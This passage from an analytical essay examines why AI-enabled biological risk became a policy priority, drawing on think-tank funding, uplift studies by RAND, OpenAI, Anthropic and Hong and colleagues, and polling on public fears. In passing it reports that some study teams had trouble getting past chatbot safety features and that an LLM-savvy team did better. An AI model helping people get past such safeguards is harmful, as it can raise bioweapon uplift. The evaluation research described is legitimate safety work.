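Critics told Politico that this network was drawing Congress's attention away from harms AI was already causing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave bias, misinformation and weakened privacy as examples. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on policies in which their funders had a stake.

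The people and organisations involved rejected most of this:

- **Open Philanthropy:** Its spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, and denied that money motivated its work on AI.
- **Horizon:** Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks.
- **RAND:** Its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said funders could not influence its findings, and that Matheny had no financial interest in Anthropic despite his seat on a trust that helps to oversee the company.
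- **CSET and CNAS:** CSET said it had complete independence over its research, while CNAS said it took no institutional positions on policy.
- **Senate offices:** Blumenthal's and Martin Heinrich's spokespeople said that the senators made their own decisions. Todd Young's said that his biosecurity fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking".

Young's reply is a problem for the view that biosecurity experts put the risk on the agenda, because his fellow was the only person in these offices whom Politico identified as working on biosecurity. The others were mostly AI specialists. The reporting is stronger evidence for the growing influence of people worried about catastrophic risks of every kind than for that of biosecurity experts in particular.

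RAND provides a stronger link between the two fields. Jeff Alstott, a scientist there who had worked in the Biden White House, testified to a Senate panel in September 2023 about existential risks from AI, especially those involving biosecurity. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that the following month Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed an executive action due from the White House a week later. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) summarises a second Politico investigation, which found that RAND had played a critical role in drafting the order. Hiday replied that doing research and sharing it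 was RAND's job.

None of this shows that donors dictated the advice. Supporters and critics of the network both told Politico that it had grown because Congress and federal agencies had so few technology experts of their own. Some of it had also grown in response to ChatGPT. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) found that several well-funded AI policy groups had formed in the preceding months, most of them linked to effective altruism. Experts drew attention to the new technology, but its arrival evidently also brought more of them to Washington.

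### What fear could not supply

Testing a chatbot's knowledge of virology and acting on the results both take expertise that ministers and the public did not gain from living through COVID-19. Someone has to work out which knowledge attackers lack, write questions about it, and tell a correct answer from a plausible but false one. A company that wants to act on the results also needs a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Gryphon's staff could do the early parts of this work because they had spent decades in biosecurity.

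The fear that AI could cause a pandemic was too vague to test, so specialists also had to break it into separate claims. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), a paper from the same month as the MIT exercise, distinguished language models from biological design tools. It warned that language models could let more people use capabilities that already existed. Researchers can test that claim by comparing novices who have a chatbot with novices who do not.

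Specialists gave reasons for doubt as well as alarm. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes later work in which biodefence experts reached mixed conclusions about a newer model. In that work, even the best plan by a participant with AI contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim argues that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. Memories of a pandemic would not produce arguments of this kind, so the arguments are good evidence that specialists shaped what companies and officials believed about the risk, whether or not they made anyone more afraid of it.

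This argument is more convincing about how a vague fear became a programme of tests than about why the tests began with biology. Anthropic described its biological work as a test project, and Amodei told senators that he only suspected similar misuse was possible in the cyber, chemical and nuclear fields. If the company had approached hackers first, he might have brought the Senate alarming results about hacking instead.

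Anthropic later said it had focused on biological weapons early because of its assessment of the potential consequences. That assessment may have come from specialists, who had warned about engineered pandemics for decades. It may have come from effective altruism, since Open Philanthropy funded both AI safety and biosecurity, and one of its senior officers sat on Anthropic's four-member board. COVID-19 may have influenced it too. The public statements of 2023 do not show which mattered most, and this is the largest gap in the case that biosecurity experts put the risk on the agenda.

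### Did AI researchers share the worry?

If most AI researchers already feared engineered diseases, biosecurity specialists may have made less difference than the events of 2023 suggest. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked 2,778 researchers how much concern various AI scenarios deserved (Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). The news site DailyAI reported that over 70 per cent expressed significant worry that AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses.

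The survey shows that concern about engineered viruses extended well beyond biosecurity specialists by 2023. But respondents were similarly concerned about misinformation and authoritarian control, so the result does not explain why companies and governments singled out biology. Respondents were also given a description of the danger to judge, and many people who agree that engineered viruses deserve serious concern would not have raised the subject on their own.

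An open question is a better test of what worries researchers. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team asked, "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that existential threats were not researchers' chief worry. A biological attack need not threaten human existence, so this is only indirect evidence about concern over engineered viruses, but it suggests that most AI researchers do not think first of the catastrophic dangers that dominate company safety policies.

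Neither survey can show what researchers believed before ChatGPT's release. By the time many of them answered the AI Impacts survey, executives and specialists may already have persuaded them.

### Did the pandemic create the experts?

Guerra came to biosecurity because of COVID-19. If most of the people who raised the alarm in 2023 had done the same, the pandemic would account for much of the influence that this explanation attributes to experts.

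The careers of some of these experts suggest that they were concerned about biological risk before COVID-19. Casagrande had inspected weapons for the United Nations, and his staff had decades of experience. Matheny had been the founding director of CSET, which opened in 2019. Governments also employed biodefence specialists long before the pandemic. Beth Cameron had served four presidents and led the White House office for global health security and biodefence, according to her introduction on a 2023 episode of the podcast A Moment in Health with Dr. Ashish Jha. It is harder to tell when Esvelt became concerned. In 2022 he published a paper about preparing for a future in which "thousands can release new pandemics", which shows that he was concerned before the MIT exercise, but not that he was concerned before 2020.

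Ashish Jha's career supports the opposite view. He was a physician and health-policy scholar when Brown University chose him to lead its School of Public Health, weeks before COVID-19 became a crisis in the United States. In 2022 he took leave to coordinate the White House response, a job he held for 14 months, according to Brown University's *After leading federal COVID-19 response, Dr. Ashish Jha to resume role* (2023). In Indiaspora's *The Biological Threat Landscape has Changed. BioRadar Is Our Answer* (2026), written with Nikki Romanik, Jha recalls that Liz Sherwood-Randall, the president's homeland security adviser, then stopped him in a hallway and asked for help with something that was keeping her awake. He says he learned over the following months how many laboratories were doing risky work and how powerful the tools for engineering pathogens had become.

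Brown University's *School of Public Health Dean Dr. Ashish K. Jha to depart Brown* (2025) announced that Jha would leave to lead an initiative against emerging biological threats. He co-founded BioRadar, which is building a system to detect outbreaks early, and in February 2026 the Belfer Center appointed him to work on biological risk and emerging technology.

Jha got his White House job because of COVID-19, but by his own account a security official, Sherwood-Randall, made him afraid of engineered threats. He would probably never have had that conversation without the pandemic, but he might have gone on thinking mostly about natural disease if he hadn't met someone like her. His case therefore supports both explanations. But it came too late to explain the alarm of 2023, when he was finishing his work on COVID-19 and returning to Brown.

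The pandemic probably also brought students and money into the field, though the evidence is rough. Brown's School of Public Health opened a Pandemic Center in 2022, and the school's graduate enrolment more than doubled after 2020, to over 660. Those students also study subjects such as drug overdoses and climate change, so the total is a poor measure of how many chose biosecurity. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reports that COVID-19 led to more federal research on defence against bioweapons, and that staff cuts early in Donald Trump's second term then depleted the White House's expertise. Fear of AI-assisted attacks kept growing despite the cuts, but companies and think tanks had their own specialists by then, so this is only weak evidence that the concern could survive without experts.

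COVID-19 may also have helped the experienced specialists by giving them better arguments than they had in 2019. Soice and colleagues pointed out that the virus had killed at least 20 million people, more than a large nuclear device would kill in a major city. They also expected the public to accept limits on what chatbots learn about dangerous viruses, because most people believed pandemics could start in laboratories.

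Amodei's written testimony, by contrast, does not mention COVID-19 or pandemics. In the previous section's invented example, 10 per cent of authors whom the pandemic had persuaded would leave it out, compared with 20 per cent of those who were already worried. An omission would therefore halve the odds that the pandemic had persuaded the author, so it would be stronger evidence than a mention. The real percentages are unknown, and the calculation concerns only what persuaded Amodei. The pandemic may still have influenced how the senators received his testimony, since they had lived through it too and did not need him to remind them of it.

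## The case that model capability and institutional needs drove the priority

Language models improved quickly at biology after 2022, and the simplest explanation of the alarm is that people noticed this improvement. On this view, ministers and executives would have worried about AI and disease in 2023 even without a pandemic or persuasive specialists. But the models were improving at many other subjects too, so capability alone doesn't explain the choice of biology. The needs of the institutions that had to respond may explain it, because biological harm was a danger they could define, test for and agree on.

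### A chemical warning before ChatGPT

An early demonstration of how AI might help makers of chemical weapons came in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, which works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had held a conference on how people could misuse drug-discovery software. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, describes how a thought experiment for that conference became a real computation. A small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, set its software to look for poisons instead of medicines. In less than six hours, on a 2015 Mac, it produced 40,000 candidate molecules, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Some were known chemical weapons, and many appeared to be new.

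The new molecules existed only as computer predictions. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), a rebuttal published the following month, called the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already had enough chemical weapons. The objection is that a new poison gives little uplift to somebody who could already make an existing one, and anyone who couldn't would probably struggle to make the new one too.

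The demonstration attracted press coverage but far less alarm than there was in 2023. Model capability can explain the difference, because drug-design software is a specialist's tool, while anyone could try ChatGPT. Memories of the pandemic explain it less well, since they were fresher in March 2022 than a year later. But this comparison is an imperfect test, because poisons don't spread from person to person, so the demonstration gave people no particular reason to think of COVID-19.

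### The first controlled tests

If model capability drove the concern about biological risk, people with a chatbot in 2023 should have planned a biological attack measurably better than people with only the internet. RAND and OpenAI both tested this and published their results in January 2024.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 teams of three play attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan for one of four scenarios. Some teams had a language model as well as the internet. Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for practical feasibility. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), so a plan with 9 for biology and 1 for practicality would get 3 overall, rather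 than the 5 an ordinary average would give.

The study found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans from teams with a language model and plans from teams without one. According to DailyAI, the plans from teams with models were marginally less viable, and no team produced a workable one. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help with planning a biological attack.

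OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test of 100 people, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Gryphon wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. The biologists among them had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, average scores with GPT-4 were 0.88 points higher for biologists and 0.25 points higher for students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

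Both studies were too small to rule out a real effect, and OpenAI acknowledged that its study could have detected only very large ones. Walsh (2024) also pointed out that the gains in OpenAI's study would have counted as statistically significant without a correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers use such corrections because 20 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent standard should produce about one false alarm.

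Walsh pointed to another result from the RAND study. Some teams struggled to get past the chatbots' safety features, so RAND added a team with a lot of experience with language models but no background in biology. Its average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. One team is weak evidence, but its score suggests that participants' skill mattered more than whether they had a chatbot.

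These results don't fit the simplest version of the capability explanation well. Biden signed his executive order three months before either study appeared. Officials had heard about Anthropic's tests with Gryphon, which showed that the models could supply a good deal of information, but no public study had yet compared people with and without access to a chatbot.

### What the evidence supported at the end of 2024

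*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) reviewed the public research and concluded that it did not support the popular concerns. It found four studies of whether language models helped people plan an attack. The MIT classroom exercise had no comparison group. The RAND and OpenAI studies found no significant gain, and Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without giving enough detail for outsiders to judge it. The paper listed the consultancy Gryphon as a participant in every study except MIT's, so much of the evidence depended on one firm.

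They contrasted this thin evidence with the policies governments had already adopted. British and American institutes were developing biological tests, and the EU's AI Act mentioned biological risk. Biden's order set a lower computing-power threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for other models.

Some reviewers worked for Cohere and Mistral, AI developers that such policies would affect, though most came from universities and research institutes. The reviewers called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and wanted research on every stage between an idea and an outbreak.

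Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), including Tom Inglesby, had read the same early studies differently in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*. They argued that a few small experiments could not predict what later models would do, and that governments should arrange tests before those models arrived. The two papers disagree less than their tone suggests, because Peppin and colleagues judged the models of 2024, while Pannu and colleagues worried about the next ones. A government that accepted both would still have to decide how much to spend on a danger that nobody had yet measured.

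### Stronger safeguards without proof

In 2025, AI companies decided not to wait for proof that a model needed stronger protections before applying them. Anthropic's policy sets capability thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company must apply stronger protections to a model unless it has established that the model is far enough below those thresholds. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing these protections before any model needed them. It applied them to Claude Opus 4 at its release that May without having determined whether the model required them, and said it might remove them if further tests showed that it did not.

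OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), it was the first product that OpenAI had rated High for biological risk. A High rating means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that this one could. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating soon afterwards, with the same caveat. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the approach as an example for other developers.

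The ratings show that the companies could no longer rule out dangerous uplift, not that they had found it. A reader who sees only the ratings could easily mistake them for measurements of danger.

The companies had evidence that models were becoming more able to help someone acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude went from below expert level to well above it within a year on SecureBio's test of troubleshooting virology lab work. Anthropic also gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. This was a clear change from RAND's result with 2023 models.

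Evidence from real laboratories was much weaker. In 2024 Anthropic had eight people carry out basic laboratory procedures, and those with Claude did no better than those without it. Everyone did surprisingly well, which led Anthropic to suspect that hands-on skill was less of an obstacle than many people thought. The group was too small and the tasks too easy for either result to mean much.

### Novices in a real laboratory

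Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger test, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but received only safety training. A random half had only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

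Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from the models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters to their multiplying it by more than two and a half.

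Other results suggested a modest benefit. Participants with the models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of those with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis afterwards because so few participants had finished, so it deserves less weight than their planned comparison.

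Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any language model. Over the weeks, people without the models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with the models became less convinced that they were helping. Like the people without models, a minister who has never tried to grow cells with a chatbot's advice may overestimate how much it helps, and so overestimate the danger.

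Other researchers believe that tests have underestimated the risk. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that three models from 2024 could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon, and that safety assessments gave too much weight to the difficulty of hands-on work. Their evidence came from conversations with the models and from historical cases. The trial by Hong and colleagues is a better test of uplift because novices tried to use such advice, but it lasted eight weeks, and an attacker might persist for longer. The trial also used models that were more than a year old by late 2026, so it can't show what novices would manage with newer ones.

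### Did the priority run ahead of the evidence?

Institutions acted before public studies had shown that the models gave anyone much help:

| Year | What institutions did | Public evidence of uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Senate warnings, company promises and Biden's order | The MIT exercise, with no comparison group, and outline accounts of Anthropic's private tests |
| 2024 | British and American institutes developed biological tests | No significant gain in the studies by Mouton and colleagues and OpenAI |
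| 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI applied stronger safeguards | Much better written plans in Anthropic's trial, but no gain in its small laboratory pilot |
| 2026 | OpenAI rated its new models High again, and Britain announced its biosecurity lab | No significant gain on the main outcome for Hong and colleagues, with signs of a modest benefit |

Biological risk therefore became a priority before there was evidence that the models made an attack easier. Its priority corresponded more closely to the models' knowledge of biology, and most closely to what people expected of later models. In July 2023, Amodei predicted serious danger within two to three years. He was partly right, in that models were much more useful for writing plans by the end of that period, but nobody had shown that they made novices much more successful in a laboratory.

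Acting early can still be reasonable. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the trial ended, and the companies had released newer models by then. A developer that waited for a full laboratory trial before adding safeguards would always add them after releasing a newer model. The trial also did not refute the companies' caution, because they had said only that they could not rule out meaningful help for novices, and a confidence interval that reaches 2.62 doesn't rule it out.

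But this defence applies to any danger that is growing and hard to measure. It explains why companies might act on weak evidence, but not why they started with biology. Anthropic's own reasons were that a virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker first infects, and that the materials for biological work had become cheaper and easier to buy. The company described the subject as one of "low-probability/high-impact scenarios", and said its staff disagreed about how large the risk was.

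Neither reason depends on COVID-19, and Anthropic does not mention the pandemic in its explanation. But RAND's report opens with the harm done by "even a moderate pandemic".

### The comparison with cyber risk

By late 2026, cyber risk had become at least as prominent a concern as biological risk, and both test results and real incidents supported this concern. OpenAI still rated its newest models High for biological risk, the level it had first used in July 2025.

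Measured capability and actual damage were enough to make hacking a leading concern about AI, without any earlier hacking disaster remotely comparable to COVID-19. Anyone who claims that AI biological risk could never have become prominent without the pandemic has to explain why biology would have needed such an event when hacking did not.

The comparison with cyber risk can't show that biology would have become a leading concern without COVID-19, because the two concerns rose differently. Concern about hacking reached its height once models could demonstrably hack. Biology was a leading concern in 2023, when controlled tests had not shown that models helped, and it remained one in 2026 without a known attack. Biology in 2023 would not have met the standard of evidence that cyber risk met in 2026, so something else must have contributed to its priority. Expected severity, the influence of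 specialists and the pandemic are all possible explanations.

Cyber risk is also a poor guide to how much attention biological risk would have received without a pandemic. Most computer users had worried about hackers for years, so the danger was familiar even without a single great disaster. It also had its own specialists and government agencies, and it was always on the agenda, since the companies' promises at the White House in July 2023 mentioned biosecurity and cybersecurity together.

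Chemical weapons would be a closer comparison, because they are also weapons of mass destruction but no recent event like COVID-19 had made them vivid. OpenAI's threshold covers biology and chemistry together, and Anthropic's protections also extend to radiological and nuclear weapons. A company reacting mainly to the pandemic would have little reason to group diseases with poisons and radioactive material, but arms-control officials had done so for decades. This suggests that the companies took their categories from national security. Anthropic still concentrated on biology first, however, so those categories only partly explain the priority.

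### Why biology suited the institutions

Companies and testing institutes need dangers they can test for. Biology had an advantage here before either ChatGPT or COVID-19. Pannu and colleagues point out that scientists had spent decades working out which kinds of life-science research could cause a catastrophe through accident or misuse. In 2018 a panel of the US National Academies listed worrying biological capabilities and the obstacles to each. Pannu and colleagues used that list to identify which obstacles AI might lower. Nobody had a comparable list for the loss of control over AI systems.

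Security agencies were also familiar with the subject. Governments had agreed to restrict biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. An official who knew nothing about language models could assign a warning about AI and weapons to an existing portfolio. In July 2024, for example, CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, included AI in its regular seminars on chemical security. The speaker was Sean Ekins of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, one of Urbina's co-authors. His slides appear in *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security* (Ekins, 2024).

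Politicians of both parties could support action too. Few voters object to stopping bioterrorists, whereas efforts to address bias and misinformation quickly lead to arguments about whose speech a company should restrict. Biden's order covered biological threats, and the AI Action Plan that the Trump administration published in 2025 included biosecurity measures, which Anthropic welcomed. Because the priority lasted through a change of president, it probably had broader support than one group of advisers could provide.

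The biological safeguards also placed a fairly small burden on the companies. Anthropic described its new protections as narrow, and said they used a moderate amount of extra computing power and occasionally blocked a question wrongly. Few customers need detailed help with dangerous viruses, but many pay for help with software, and a programmer who wants to fix a security flaw may ask much the same question as a hacker who wants to use it. Strict limits on hacking would therefore have burdened the companies more, which may be one reason biological safeguards came first.

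This explanation also fits the neglect of ordinary biosecurity. CSET warned that focusing only on AI could distract from older gaps, such as unclear rules on risky research. AI companies and AI institutes could test models, but they had no authority over laboratories. If they prioritized dangers partly by what they could do about them, biology would get a lot of attention within AI policy and much less outside it, which is roughly what happened.

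The argument has two weaknesses. Hacking is at least as easy to test as biology, since a model either breaks into a network or fails, and it is equally familiar to security agencies and no more partisan. These advantages explain why companies wrote thresholds for weapons and hacking instead of bias, but do little to explain why biology came before hacking. Only the lower cost of biological safeguards clearly separates the two, and no company has given that as a reason.

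The other weakness is that an institution may find a danger convenient without having chosen it for that reason. Amodei's advice that senators should practise on nearer dangers is the best direct evidence of a choice made for convenience, but even he presented biological attack as a real threat.

### The argument over open weights

Advocates of open models have charged that developers of closed models used fear of bioweapons to argue for rules that would hold back their open competitors. Open developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone can then run the model on their own computers and retrain it. Closed developers keep the weights private and let people use the model only through the company's own service.

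Biological risk is an effective argument against publishing model weights. A company that runs its own model can filter questions, watch for misuse and add protections later, but it can't do any of this with a copy on somebody else's computer. Anthropic's stronger protections include more than 100 security controls, mostly meant to stop thieves from stealing the weights and running the model without safeguards. A developer that adopted the same standard could hardly publish the weights of a model that needed these protections, because anyone could then run it without safeguards.

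Critics could also say that this argument ran ahead of the evidence. Mouton and colleagues list, as one contribution to the debate, a statement by the AI researcher Andrew Ng whose title refers to "Vastly Overhyped Fears of Catastrophe". An open model's uplift depends on what the internet and other models already offer, and in 2024 the public studies had found no significant gain from any language model. Brent and McKelvey do argue that the three models they tested were dangerous, but only one of them, Meta's Llama 3.1, was open. The other two came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which kept their weights private, so if the models were as dangerous as Brent and McKelvey argue, private weights had not prevented the problem.

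The reply is that the technical point is true regardless of who profits from it. Pannu and colleagues describe an academic group that published a biological model after leaving certain viruses out of its training data as a precaution. Within weeks, other scientists had retrained the model on the kind of data the group had left out. OpenAI and Anthropic can at least tighten the filters on a model after release, but no one can do that once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights. The concern also came from people outside the companies with something to sell. More than 100 people, many of them academics who build biological models, had promised to help test such systems before release.

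Commercial interest may well have made some companies more willing to repeat the warning, but it doesn't explain well why the warning was about disease. A company that only wanted a case against open weights could have cited cyber risk instead, because people can also remove an open model's safeguards against hacking.

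## Whether the public became more afraid of biological attack

If memories of COVID-19 made people more afraid of biological attack, polls from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, should show that fear rising. The best American survey series on this comes from Chapman University in California, which has asked a national sample about dozens of fears almost every year since 2014. Fear of pandemics was far higher in its January 2021 survey than before COVID-19, but was back near its old level by 2022. Fear of biological warfare rose much less but stayed above its earlier level. Americans probably did become a little more afraid of biological attack, though fear of war explains the rise at least as well as the pandemic does.

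### Fear of biological warfare since 2018

Chapman's respondents rate how afraid they are of each item on a long list of possible fears. The table gives the percentage who said they were "afraid" or "very afraid". The 2018 figures are from Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears, 2018* (2018) and the 2019 figures are from Sheth's *America's Top Fears 2019* (2019). The rest are from two Chapman University comparisons of successive surveys, *Chapman Survey of American Fears 2020/21 and 2022 Compared* and *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11*.

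| Survey | Biological warfare | Pandemic or major epidemic | Terrorist attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.7 | 38.6 | 43.8 |
| July 2019 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 51.4 |
| January 2021 | 49.3 | 55.8 | 48.8 |
| 2022 | 51.5 | 42.4 | 49.1 |
| 2024 | 52.5 | 41.2 | 52.7 |
| 2025 | 52.3 | 45.2 | 49.9 |

In spring 2023, Chapman University (2023) surveyed 1,014 adults, and 49.5 per cent of them feared biological warfare.

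The series has no figure for 2020 because the pandemic prevented that year's survey, according to Chapman University's *What are Americans really afraid of?* (2025). The university ran the next survey early to partly fill the gap, but the series would not show a jump in fear of biological attack that began in spring 2020 and faded by the winter.

Chapman also changed its question about pandemics. Until January 2021 it asked about "a pandemic or a major epidemic", which could include COVID-19. From 2022 it asked about a new one. The fall from 55.8 to 42.4 per cent is therefore partly due to the wording, but other answers suggest that much of it was real. Fear of catching COVID-19, which Chapman asked about in the same words both times, fell from 38.0 to 22.9 per cent. The Lowy Institute's *2022 Report* (2022) found that the share of Australians who saw epidemics as a critical threat fell from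 76 per cent in 2020 to 42 per cent in 2022, though the wording of that question also changed after 2020.

Biological warfare rose from 25th among Americans' fears in 2019 to tenth in 2024, but the change in rank makes the increase in fear look larger than it was. The 2024 figure of 52.5 per cent would have ranked only thirteenth in 2019, when several other fears were more common.

### The change from 2019 to January 2021

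The two surveys on either side of the pandemic's first year are the most useful for testing the salience explanation. Between them, fear of biological warfare rose 2.7 points while fear of a terrorist attack fell 2.6, so biological warfare gained 5.3 points relative to terrorism. This looks like the effect we would expect if the pandemic made people think of disease as a weapon.

But each survey reached only about a thousand people, and a different thousand might have answered differently. The usual estimate of this uncertainty, at the 95 per cent level, is:

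margin of error = 1.96 × √(design effect × p × (1 − p) ÷ sample size)

Here p is the share who said they were afraid. The design effect accounts for weighting, in which pollsters count some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population. Rapoport, Kline and Enterline (2025), in *Survey of American Fears Methods Report*, calculated a design effect of 1.35 for the 2025 survey, so its 1,015 respondents gave about as much precision as a simple random sample of 750.

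If the same design effect applied earlier, the 2019 survey of 1,219 people had a margin of error of about 3.3 points. Chapman usually surveys between 1,000 and 1,200 people, and assuming 1,000 for January 2021 gives a margin of about 3.6 points. The margin for the difference between the two surveys is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, or about 4.9 points. The rise of 2.7 points is well within that margin. The true change could have been between a fall of about 2 points and a rise of nearly 8.

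The relative rise of 5.3 points is harder to assess, because the same people answered both questions. Someone who fears terrorist attacks probably fears biological warfare too, and the more closely the two answers are correlated, the less the gap between them varies by chance. The margin of error would be about 6.9 points if the answers were unrelated, 5.3 with a correlation of 0.4 (where 1 would mean that the answers always matched), and 4.3 with a correlation of 0.6. The relative rise is therefore statistically significant only if the correlation is above roughly 0.4, which is quite plausible for two such similar fears.

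A bigger problem is the choice of 2019 as the starting point. Fear of a terrorist attack had jumped 7.6 points in the year before, so 2019 may simply have been an unusually high reading. Measured from 2018, biological warfare rose 4.6 points and terrorist attack 5.0, and the relative rise disappears. The result also depends on which fear is used for comparison:

| Fear | Change in points, 2018 to January 2021 | Change in points, 2019 to January 2021 |
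|---|---|---|
| Pandemic or major epidemic | +17.2 | +13.0 |
| Biological warfare | +4.6 | +2.7 |
| Terrorist attack | +5.0 | −2.6 |
| Nuclear weapons attack | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| Iran using nuclear weapons | +6.9 | +3.2 |
| Cyberterrorism | −1.5 | −8.2 |

Fear of biological warfare rose relative to fear of nuclear attack and cyberterrorism, which gives some support to the salience explanation. But it fell relative to fear of Iran's nuclear weapons, and COVID-19 is very unlikely to have made people more afraid of Iran. Both results hold from either starting point, so anyone who chose the comparison after seeing the numbers could get the answer they wanted.

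Fear of biological warfare may also have been rising before the pandemic. It rose 1.9 points from 2018 to 2019. At the same yearly pace, it would have reached about 49.4 per cent 18 months later, in January 2021, almost exactly the 49.3 per cent that Chapman found. The January 2021 figure could therefore be explained without the pandemic, although two surveys are too few to establish a trend, and many other fears that had been growing before 2019 fell afterwards.

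Fear of pandemics rose 13 points from 2019, nearly five times as much as fear of biological warfare. So even if COVID-19 caused the whole increase in fear of biological warfare, little of the fear of pandemics spread to fear of attack. These figures fit well with the earlier objection that a natural pandemic would mostly make people fear another natural pandemic.

### What Ipsos found in 2020

The polling company Ipsos surveyed people in 2020 as part of a yearly poll in around 30 countries, which asks whether various events are a real threat in the next twelve months. These include a major epidemic in the respondent's own country and a nuclear, biological or chemical attack somewhere in the world. *Citizens of 33 Countries Assess Threats and Engagement in International Affairs* (Bricker, 2022) gives the averages up to 2022. The later figures are from Ipsos (2023) and Ipsos (2025), and those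 for 2024 were calculated from the changes Ipsos reported a year later.

| Year | Epidemic (%) | Nuclear, biological or chemical attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 51 | 68 |
| 2020 | 78 | 67 |
| 2021 | 70 | 66 |
| 2022 | 60 | 75 |
| 2023 | 63 | 71 |
| 2024 | 62 | 72 |
| 2025 | 60 | 72 |

Worry about an epidemic rose 27 points in 2020, while worry about an attack fell one point. In the United States, worry about an epidemic rose from 66 to 87 per cent, and worry about an attack fell from 73 to 68. In Canada, worry about an epidemic rose 28 points and worry about an attack fell 10. These figures are the most direct evidence against the idea that the pandemic made people more afraid of an attack.

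These answers are weaker evidence than they look, because the question covered three kinds of weapon at once. Someone who already worried about a nuclear attack would have said yes in 2019 and yes again in 2020, even if they had also become terrified of engineered viruses. Only the third or so of people who had not seen any of the three as a real threat could switch from no to yes. A fall in fear of nuclear weapons could also have cancelled out a rise in fear of biological ones.

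Worry about a terrorist attack at home fell from 65 to 58 per cent in 2020. Worry about the three weapons therefore rose by 6 points relative to worry about terrorism, close to the 5.3 points in the Chapman comparison. Worry about terrorism had already been falling for years, from 72 per cent in 2017, and people who were staying at home had less reason to fear a bomb in a crowd. The relative rise therefore need not mean that COVID-19 kept fear of biological attack up while other fears of violence fell, as a defender of the salience explanation could argue. Worry about hacking and worry about natural disasters each also fell by one point in 2020, so worry about the three weapons did not rise relative to either.

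### Fear of war after 2022

The largest change in the Ipsos series came in 2022, when worry about an attack rose 9 points and worry about an epidemic fell 10. If memories of the pandemic had been driving fear of an attack, that fear should have fallen too.

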